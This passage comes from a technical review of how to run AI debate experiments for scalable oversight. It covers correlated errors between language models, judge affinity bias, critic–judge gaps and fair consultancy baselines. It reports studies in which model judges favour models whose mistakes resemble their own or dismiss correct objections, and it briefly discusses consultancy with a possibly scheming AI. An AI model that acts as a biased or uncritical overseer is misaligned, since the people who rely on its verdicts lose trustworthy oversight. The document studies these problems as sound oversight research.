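Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

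Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The table gives the change in agreement in percentage points. The last row adds up their coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Two more accurate models | +5.0 | +13.5 |

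On Helm, how often two models make the same errors depends far more on their accuracy than on who developed them. Two strong models from different companies would typically share more of their wrong answers than two weak ones from the same company. Some shared errors are also hard to predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

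Counting only joint errors prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right, but it doesn't correct for tempting wrong options. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two silly ones, two models with nothing in common that both get it wrong will agree on the plausible one much more than a third of the time.

This measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which determines how much shared errors harm a debate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A debate on those questions could nearly always have included a model that answered correctly, if the experimenter had known which one to pick.

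### CAPA, a measure of similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts with the probability that two models would agree if each drew an answer at random from its own distribution:

c_obs = average over questions of [sum over options o of p₁(o) × p₂(o)]

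Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are just as accurate. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, then

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × [average of 1/(number of options − 1)]

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum. In an invented example, two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413. If their observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is 0.187/0.587, or about 0.32.

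An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy but records only whether each answer is right or wrong. It therefore counts two models as identical even if they give different wrong answers to every question. CAPA treats those different answers as disagreement, and it distinguishes an answer given 51% probability from one given 99%. But it assumes that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, and it doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others.

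To test the effect on judging, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all significant, after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions.

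Goel and colleagues call judges' higher scores for similar models affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce those scores without any favouritism, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will tend to mark it correct. The same mechanism appears in Kim and colleagues' data when one model's answers are used as the answer key for the others. The judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepts their shared mistakes.

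Differences between models also seem to help when a weak model supervises a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The less similar the two models were, the more the strong model improved (r = −0.85). The correlation falls to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so that difference may explain most of the raw relationship. They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. All of these results are correlational, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

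### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli averaged the correlation between errors over all 36 pairs of judges and applied a formula from survey sampling:

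n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average correlation. With k = 9 and φ̄ = 0.391, the effective number is 9/4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to judges of product data and found that 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 had an effective number of about 2.6.

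A proposer, critic and judge with Kohli's average correlation would count as 1.7 independent checkers. That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is for votes, whereas in a debate one good argument can outweigh two mistaken models. How a judge should combine evidence from correlated sources is an open problem, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason debate may not work.

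All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.456.

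Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong answers came from the judges' readiness to say "contradiction". But convention probably doesn't explain all the shared errors, since the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A judge that works differently from the debaters can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied decision models, which write no text and only return a probability for each permitted answer. They compared 84 wrong ratings that one decision model, Jev, gave with especially high confidence with three ordinary language models' ratings of the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.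 For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

The chance figure is how often each language model gives that wrong rating on other items with the same criterion and the same right answer, so it already accounts for general habits such as marking too low.

However, confident errors are an extreme sample. Over all of Jev's errors, the excess above chance ranged from 8.6 to 34.2 points, depending on the dataset. Human raters also disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that several people had rated, so many of these errors may have been matters of judgement. The Decider is less different from other language models than its output format suggests, since Perplexity built it from a Qwen model and its training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label synthetic examples.

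### Using contradictions when there is no answer key

All the measures so far require known right answers, which are missing in the cases where people would most want to use debate. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, and ask each model about both claims separately. Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and nobody needs to know which claim is false to see that. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. This gives a lower bound, which they call the consistency floor:

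share of pairs on which both models accept both claims ≤ share of pairs on which both accept the false claim

Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100. In six of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both accept only the false claim, for example by saying that 61 is larger than 72 and denying that it is smaller. These answers are wrong but consistent, so without an answer key, checking for contradictions cannot distinguish them from the answers of two models that agree on the truth.

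Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves. A model trained to treat opposites consistently would have a floor close to zero, even if it shared many errors with other models.

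In a debate study, the experimenter could ask the critic and the judge separately whether "this solution is correct" and whether "this solution contains an error". If a model's two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the rate of contradictions sets a lower bound on how often the model errs. A high rate would be a clear warning, but a low rate would provide little reassurance, because a model with a real misconception is likely to answer both questions consistently.

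### Auditing a debate study by role

When the correct answers are known, experimenters can measure the overlap in models' errors directly, which is better than inferring it from the developers' names. In one version of Gorbett and colleagues' test, which used the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version that share rose slightly.

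The audit begins with each role working alone on the same questions. The proposer answers, then before any debate the critic says whether that answer is right, and the judge rules on it without a transcript. Elasky and colleagues recorded the solo verdicts of both the critic and the judge. The judge's solo verdict matters because accuracy after a debate may only reflect what the judge already knew, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points out.

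Careless testing can also make errors overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors clustered across questions when every question shared a random seed or a set of worked examples, but not when the model drew its answers independently. Across 24 models, the largest cluster came from a preference for certain answer letters, mainly in one small Llama model. Using a separate seed for each question and rotating the answer options guards against both problems.

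To compare the overlap with chance, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. Shuffling keeps each judge's error rate in each group but breaks any link between judges on particular items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.060, far below the observed 0.391.

Finally, the study should report debate accuracy separately for each combination of solo verdicts:

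| Critic alone | Judge alone | What a right verdict after the debate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | the critic's argument corrected the judge |
| wrong | right | the judge held out against a mistaken critic |
| wrong | wrong | the argument exposed something that both had missed |
| right | right | the debate did no harm |

The most informative cases are those where the proposer's answer is wrong and both the critic and the judge accept it when working alone. Chen shows that a system that only selects among its models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. Debate can do better, because a critic that has to defend its view step by step may find an error it missed at first. If debate accuracy on these cases is near zero, debate is only passing on correct answers that one of the models already had.

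Questions that the debaters and the judge all get wrong are scarce. If they make up 5% of the questions, a 400-question study has about 20 of them. Some will be included by chance, because a judge that usually answers a question correctly may get it wrong once. The experimenter should therefore run the judge alone a second time on these questions and compare debate accuracy with the judge's accuracy on that run, rather than with zero.

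Multiple-choice questions can hide shared ignorance too, because some of the models will guess right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Overlap above chance doesn't prove that the models share a misconception, because it can also arise when both find the same solutions hard. Suppose half the flaws are in easy solutions and half are in hard ones. A critic and a judge each miss 10% of the flaws in the easy solutions and 50% of those in the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each misses 30% of all flaws, but they both miss 13%, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent overall. This is a correlation of 0.19.

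Those extra joint misses hurt the debate whatever causes them, but the cause determines the remedy. If the models share a misconception, an equally capable critic with different training may help. If the question is too hard for any model at that level, only a more capable critic will help.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added a difficulty score for each question to the kinds of analysis that Kim and Goel had used. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. This is not strong evidence against shared blind spots, because the difficulty scores came from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI models, the correlations between them became indistinguishable from noise, then reappeared as models from other developers were added. If only OpenAI models have answered a question, a misconception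 that they all share looks the same as a hard question. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough model of difficulty can account for any pattern of shared errors.

Difficulty scores for a debate study should come from people, or from models that play no part in it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) similarly excludes the model under test from the difficulty scores used to test it. A debate study would have to exclude the proposer, the critic and the judge, and preferably other models from their families.

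Outside models can't reveal a mistake that every current model makes. *RankLLM* (2026) found only 246 of 35,550 questions on which a single model family accounted for nearly all the weighted failures, and none were among the 1,000 hardest. Blind spots specific to one family may be rare, but this count excludes those that several families share.

If the answer key is wrong and every role finds the true answer, the audit lists the question as one that all roles got wrong, and a debate that reaches the truth counts as a failure. Selecting questions that good models fail also raises the proportion with wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on image benchmarks, between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images that later checks flagged as mislabelled. The problem isn't always that large. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small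 Language Models* (2026), 15 models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities, but removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that a benchmark's answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that every usable model answer contradicted the key in the same way on 8.9% of questions about images. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, so their agreement only identifies items worth checking. Statistical screening can produce a better list of items to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

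Someone who can read the source but hasn't seen the answer key or the models' answers should check every question that all roles got wrong, along with a random sample of the rest. Researchers can then report debate accuracy with and without the faulty questions. In a study of 400 questions where all roles got the same 20 or so wrong, a few bad labels could determine whether debate appears to overcome shared errors.

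## Separating a model's skill from its identity

Replacing one model with another changes skill, style and errors at the same time. Suppose that replacing a Qwen critic with a Claude critic raises judge accuracy by eight points. The Claude critic may find more bugs, its phrasing may suit the judge, or it may miss different bugs from those the judge misses. Any equally skilled critic would produce a gain that comes from finding more bugs, but a gain that comes from phrasing or blind spots depends on the particular model.

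Skill, too, consists of several abilities: solving a problem, spotting a flaw in someone else's solution, persuading a judge and judging well. A model can be good at one and mediocre at another. Much of the disagreement between debate studies arises because they measured different abilities.

### Ranking debaters by how often they win

The earlier method measured skill by persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts of each argument a debater wrote or revised. Each debater played four matches against different opponents, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the win rates. The debaters then argued against copies of themselves on a separate set of questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge reached the right answer in its self-play debates.

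Using separate questions stops one lucky set from raising both numbers. But the base model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, and GPT-4-Turbo, which outperformed the others, also picked the best drafts and judged the debates. Self-play cancels any preference the judge has for its own style, but a judge might still follow arguments from its own model more easily.

Khan and colleagues ran two relevant checks. In the first, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same matches, and accuracy still rose with the debater's strength. The ranking of the debaters changed somewhat between judges, with no clear sign that a judge ranked its own base model higher. The second check varied skill within one model. GPT-4-Turbo became more persuasive as it chose from more drafts, up to 16, and judge accuracy rose too. Only the number of drafts changed, so the debater's identity can't explain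 the trend.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends on the speakers' skill, and a study that tests one skill level measures the advantage only at that level.

Kenton and colleagues varied the judge as well as the debater. In their main experiment, Gemini Pro 1.5 made all the arguments, and the four judges described earlier evaluated them on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The judges' accuracy roughly followed their general ability. But three of the four judges came from Google, so the only evidence about judges from other developers comes from GPT-3.5.

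They then rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. Stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy on reading tasks, but made little difference on tasks where the judge could see everything. Choosing among four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. So a debater can get better at winning without helping the judge more, and matching debaters on Elo doesn't necessarily match them on how much they help.

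Both Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 a lower rating than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured models from their own family, but GPT-3.5 may also be unusually weak at debating for its level. The comparison included only one debater and no judge from outside the Gemini family, so the ratings fit both explanations.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

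Elasky and colleagues measured the skills of debater and judge separately before comparing protocols. In their debates, two copies of a stronger model, a proposer and a critic, give two rounds of simultaneous speeches to a weaker judge. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends the same solution alone. Because the solution is fixed, any difference in the verdicts comes from what the judge reads about it.

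The code tasks are 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the next grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge with macro-F1. For one class of solutions, say the incorrect ones, let TP be the number that the judge rightly puts in that class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Then

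F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = ½(F1 for correct solutions + F1 for incorrect solutions)

If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate. Its F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. The difference between accuracy and macro-F1 matters especially in consultancy, where hearing a one-sided defence makes judges more likely to approve.

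The table shows how often each model solves the task alone, and the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Debate − consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 [10.5, 17.8] |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 [6.1, 22.7] |
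| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 [6.2, 25.8] |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 [−0.9, 3.7] |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 [−3.4, 3.1] |

The null results in the last two pairings rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but not small ones.

Most of the improvement came on incorrect solutions, where F1 rose by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4 to 7 points on correct ones. The critic's effect depended on how each judge behaved without it. Seeing the critic's opening statement made the Qwen judge approve wrong solutions 35.0 points less often, and the Gemini judge 20.5 points less often. Opus 4.5 approved too few solutions when working alone. With a critic, it approved correct solutions 33.3 points more often, but it also approved wrong ones 8.5 points more often, which might be expected if the proposer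 and critic share some errors because they are the same model.

In the three pairings where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the opening statement. Removing the later speeches did not significantly change macro-F1, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a measurable skill that separates the three debaters whose debates helped from the two whose debates didn't. One candidate was the generator-verifier gap, the amount by which a model is better at checking solutions than at writing them. All five debaters had such a gap, so it can't explain the difference.

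The measure that did track the results compares two models on the same job:

critic–judge gap = macro-F1 of the critic's agree-or-disagree verdicts − macro-F1 of the judge ruling on the bare solution

This gap was slightly negative in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points in the weaker Qwen pairing. In the stronger Qwen pairing it was an estimated 15 to 20 points, based on how closely the judge's scores followed the critic's. If the critic classifies solutions no better than the judge does, the judge can learn little from it on average.

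The second condition concerns how the judge treats criticism. In samples of transcripts, Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in at least 88% of cases under both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but 31% under debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's statement as testimony instead of testing it.

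*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to decide whether a rooted tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge derived the bound itself, traced an input such as n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

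In the second case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that the program didn't contain. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

These examples make the second condition plausible, but the five results don't show that it is needed. Both conditions hold in three pairings and both fail in two, so the data contain no case with a better critic and a judge that doesn't check. The scores don't show that it is needed either. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, but a judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading the argument would match the critic exactly. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was about the same under consultancy (0.777) and debate (0.787), as it would be if the judge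 had stopped checking and copied an equally good critic.

It matters more that the judge checks the critic's claims when the critic might be dishonest, because a judge that copies the critic is no more trustworthy than the critic. These critics had no reason to mislead. A useful extra baseline would score the critic's own verdicts as if they were the judge's. If the judge does no better than that baseline, the protocol has passed on the critic's opinion, and it's hard to say that debate itself has added anything.

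### What five pairings can't separate

Each critic and judge pairing uses models from one developer, so the developer can't differ between debate and consultancy. But this also means the experiment can't show whether a critic's family matters once its skill is known. The Qwen models fall on both sides of the split, which at least shows that the developer alone doesn't determine the result.

The critic–judge gap is also confounded with general capability. The three pairings where debate helped are the most capable in the set. Among the three code pairings, the successful one has both the debater and the judge with the highest solve rates, so those results fit the explanation that debate needs capable models as well as the explanation that it needs a better critic. The logic pairings don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the task changes along with the class of model. Elasky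 and colleagues acknowledge this and present the gap as a hypothesis that fits their five cases.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need pairings for which they predict different results. The experimenter could pair a highly capable judge with an equally capable critic, or a mediocre judge with a critic that is mediocre at solving problems but good at finding faults. The first pairing is easy to arrange, and Elasky and colleagues came close to it in a follow-up.

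### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

The follow-up reused every transcript from the stronger Qwen pairing and replaced only the judge, this time using Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. It also tested both judges with a simpler prompt, which dropped four instructions from the original: to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards approval when in doubt.

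| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores barely change across the four rows, while consultancy scores rise by up to 13 points. With the original prompt, upgrading the judge cuts debate's advantage from 14.0 to 3.3 points, an interaction of −10.7. The stronger judge catches most of what the critic used to catch for it. This is better evidence for the critic–judge gap than the comparison between pairings, because the proposer, critic and problems stayed the same. However, the new judge shares the debaters' identity as well as their skill, so the upgrade doesn't fully separate the two effects.

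With the smaller judge, about half of debate's original advantage disappeared under a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge worse at consultancy. One likely reason, seen in sampled transcripts, is that the judge sometimes overruled good solutions using invented counterexamples that contained arithmetic mistakes. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing. They didn't rerun the logic pairings with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

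The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 in every format, by 2.4 to 6.9 points, so it is not better in general. Part of that drop may be a formatting problem, since the share of debate verdicts the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. Debate made no significant difference for this judge under either prompt.

A model's measured skill therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. When the judges ruled on bare solutions, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.792 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.661 with the original prompt, but with the simpler prompt Qwen3.5-35B led by 0.746 to 0.723. The two judges ruled on different proposers' solutions, which also affects the scores. An experimenter matching these judges on skill would need to measure it with the prompt used in the actual debate.

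### Choosing a fair consultancy baseline

The consultancy baseline needs the same care. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating assigned consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed the open version, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Roger argued that it can work even with an AI that may be scheming, provided that training rewards the AI for giving the most convincing answers and justifications it can. Experiments with untrained consultants don't meet that condition, and their results depend heavily on how often current models choose the true answer without being told to.

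In Kenton and colleagues' data on open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and 71% of questions with images. A judge that accepted every consultant's answer would get exactly those scores without providing any oversight. Kenton and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong choices. Judges were much more accurate in debate than in open consultancy when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

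So open consultancy makes consultancy look good when the consultant is honest and able, while assigned consultancy makes debate look good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a measure that avoids choosing between them. They run the same agent twice, arguing once for the true answer and once for the false one, and compute

agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

Here p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the agent argue for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the agent argue for that one. A judge that accepts every argument has p_T = p_F = 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be. If p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The agent's identity and ability are the same in both terms.

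In a demonstration with GPT-4o-mini as judge on 100 school mathematics questions, debate scored highest on this measure and consultancy scored below the judge working alone. The experiment is small, but the result suggests that debate's lead over consultancy doesn't depend entirely on the usual scoring method.

Debate might also win simply because it uses more compute, since it has two speakers and a consultancy has one. Elasky and colleagues tested this on two code pairings by adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first. The extra consultant did not substitute for a critic. Macro-F1 went from 0.695 to 0.717 in the stronger Qwen pairing, which is not a significant change, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 in the weaker one.

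They ran this control with the original type of prompt, but the simpler prompt raised ordinary consultancy to 0.774, a larger gain than doubling the number of consultants produced. They don't report results for two consultants under the simpler prompt, which would settle the matter, or any such control for the logic puzzles.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for double consultancy. The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In both protocols, each model defended its answer over five turns, but only in debate could it read its opponent's arguments. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset, judge and models, judges were right 57.0% of the time with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. The paper states that interactive protocols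 generally beat double consultancy, but in its results debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of the 12 combinations.

Under either protocol, these judges chose between two answers, one of which was always right, so guessing would score 50% on average, and debate did no better. Judges working alone scored 19.6%, but they had to choose among all the options, so most of the apparent gain over working alone came from narrowing the choice to two.

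The two models in each pair also differed in skill, with one right on about 35% of the disputed questions and the other on about 65%. A judge that ignored the arguments and always sided with the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, more than the actual judge scored with double consultancy, debate or the collaborative protocol that Jiang and colleagues propose, which averaged 62.1%. Any judge that can recognise the stronger model can therefore score well without weighing the arguments. Reporting each speaker's accuracy on the disputed questions, as Jiang and colleagues did, makes this shortcut visible.

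The effect of matching compute also depends on how the extra compute is used. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four points, and three votes were enough to get that gain. Repeated voting slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy. A complete set of baselines would spend debate's extra compute on a second consultant in one condition and on repeated verdicts from the judge in another.

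### Measuring each role alone

The solo verdicts that reveal shared errors also measure each role's skill, but only if the critic and the judge see the same solutions. Otherwise, one may look better only because the proposer it evaluated made more obvious mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* applies a version of this to human and model judges. It uses the same debater throughout and measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant subtopics before the debate, so any variation in the ability gap between debater and judge comes from the judge. General benchmark scores would be a poor substitute, because a model's average over many subjects is weak evidence of whether it can catch mistakes in the subject being debated.

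### Matching models across families

To learn whether a critic's family matters, an experimenter needs critics from different families that are about equally good at the critic's job. Matching their solve rates isn't enough. In Elasky and colleagues' code pairings, debate helped only in the pairing with the smallest gap in solve rates between debater and judge (8.5 points, compared with 8.7 and 13.2 in the other two).

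Experimenters should match models on the skill each role requires. For critics and judges, that skill is classification, which can be measured without running a debate. For debaters, it is persuasion, which is harder to measure because it depends on the judge, and the judge's preferences may be one of the influences the experiment is meant to remove. Ratings from several judges outside the debaters' model families would be a reasonable compromise.

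Matching two critics on accuracy takes more items than one might expect. With 400 solutions and an accuracy of 75%, one model's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.1 points if their errors are independent, so two critics with the same score could easily differ by five points in true accuracy. Choosing the closest pair from many candidates makes this worse, because some of the closeness will be luck. The experimenter should pick the pair on one set of items and confirm the match on another.

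Even models matched perfectly on accuracy differ in style and in which mistakes they make. Researchers match critics on skill so that any remaining difference between them comes from their identities.

### Varying skill inside one model

Where no good match exists, the experimenter can keep the model and vary its skill. The most tested way is to choose the best of several drafts, but this improves whatever the picker selects for, which in Kenton and colleagues' case was persuasiveness without accuracy. If the picker and the judge are the same model, choosing from more drafts also fits the argument to that judge. Using a picker from a third model family reduces this problem.

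Experimenters can also use tools to change a model's skill without replacing the model. A calculator, for example, changes how well a model does arithmetic, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave two Claude models one in some runs but not others. For a critic, a majority vote over several of its own verdicts would serve the same purpose.

A reasoning budget, the amount of working a model may do before it answers, is probably the most convenient control with current models. The working has to stay hidden from the judge, and the visible argument should keep the same length limit, or the judge will see style change along with skill. The experimenter also has to confirm that the extra reasoning helped. When Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before ruling, accuracy fell or didn't change significantly.

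These variations can also correct an imperfect match between families. Let s be a critic's score when it works alone and A the judge's score after the debate. If varying the old critic's skill shows that A rises by β points for each point of s, then

identity effect = (A_new − A_old) − β(s_new − s_old)

Suppose β is 0.6 and a critic from another family scores five points higher when working alone. Skill should then add three points to the judge's score. If the judge's score rises by seven, the other four points would be attributed to style, different errors and any other differences between the models. This estimate assumes that a point of skill is worth the same in both families, which the experimenter can test by also varying the new critic's reasoning budget.

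## Debaters drawn from different model families

An experimenter can also mix families within one debate. Models with different training may make different mistakes, which gives a mixed team more chances to catch an error. But mixing changes the team's average skill, and perhaps the skill of its best member.

Most of the evidence comes from cooperative debate, which has no judge and ends in a vote. Part of it carries over to debate before a judge, because whether two families make different mistakes doesn't depend on the protocol, and the problem of finding a fair comparison is the same. The effect of a strong member doesn't carry over. In a cooperative team, a strong member usually pulls the group towards the right answer. Before a judge, it has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and its skill then makes the judge less accurate. Cooperative teams can also fail because a member gives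 in to a confident majority, but a debater with an assigned side isn't free to give in.

### Better than the average, or better than the best?

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five multi-agent debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none reliably beat a single model reasoning step by step. The paper proposed mixing models as the remedy. Its version, Heter-MAD, sends each request to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability and leaves the debate method otherwise unchanged. An agent can therefore switch models between rounds, so this isn't quite a team of different debaters.

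They report that mixing improved all four methods they tried it on, by 2.7% to 8.2%. Those are relative gains over the average of the two uniform teams, one all GPT and one all Llama. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, recalculated the differences in percentage points and added a comparison with the better uniform team.

| Method | GPT only | Llama only | Mixed | Mixed − average | Mixed − better team |
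|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | +2.0 | −1.7 |

The GPT team did better every time, so anyone who has both models could use GPT-4o-mini throughout. Mixing models scores about two points higher than that in the two simplest methods, almost the same in ChatEval, and lower in AgentVerse. The two-point gains are still some evidence for mixing, because adding a weaker model raised the score.

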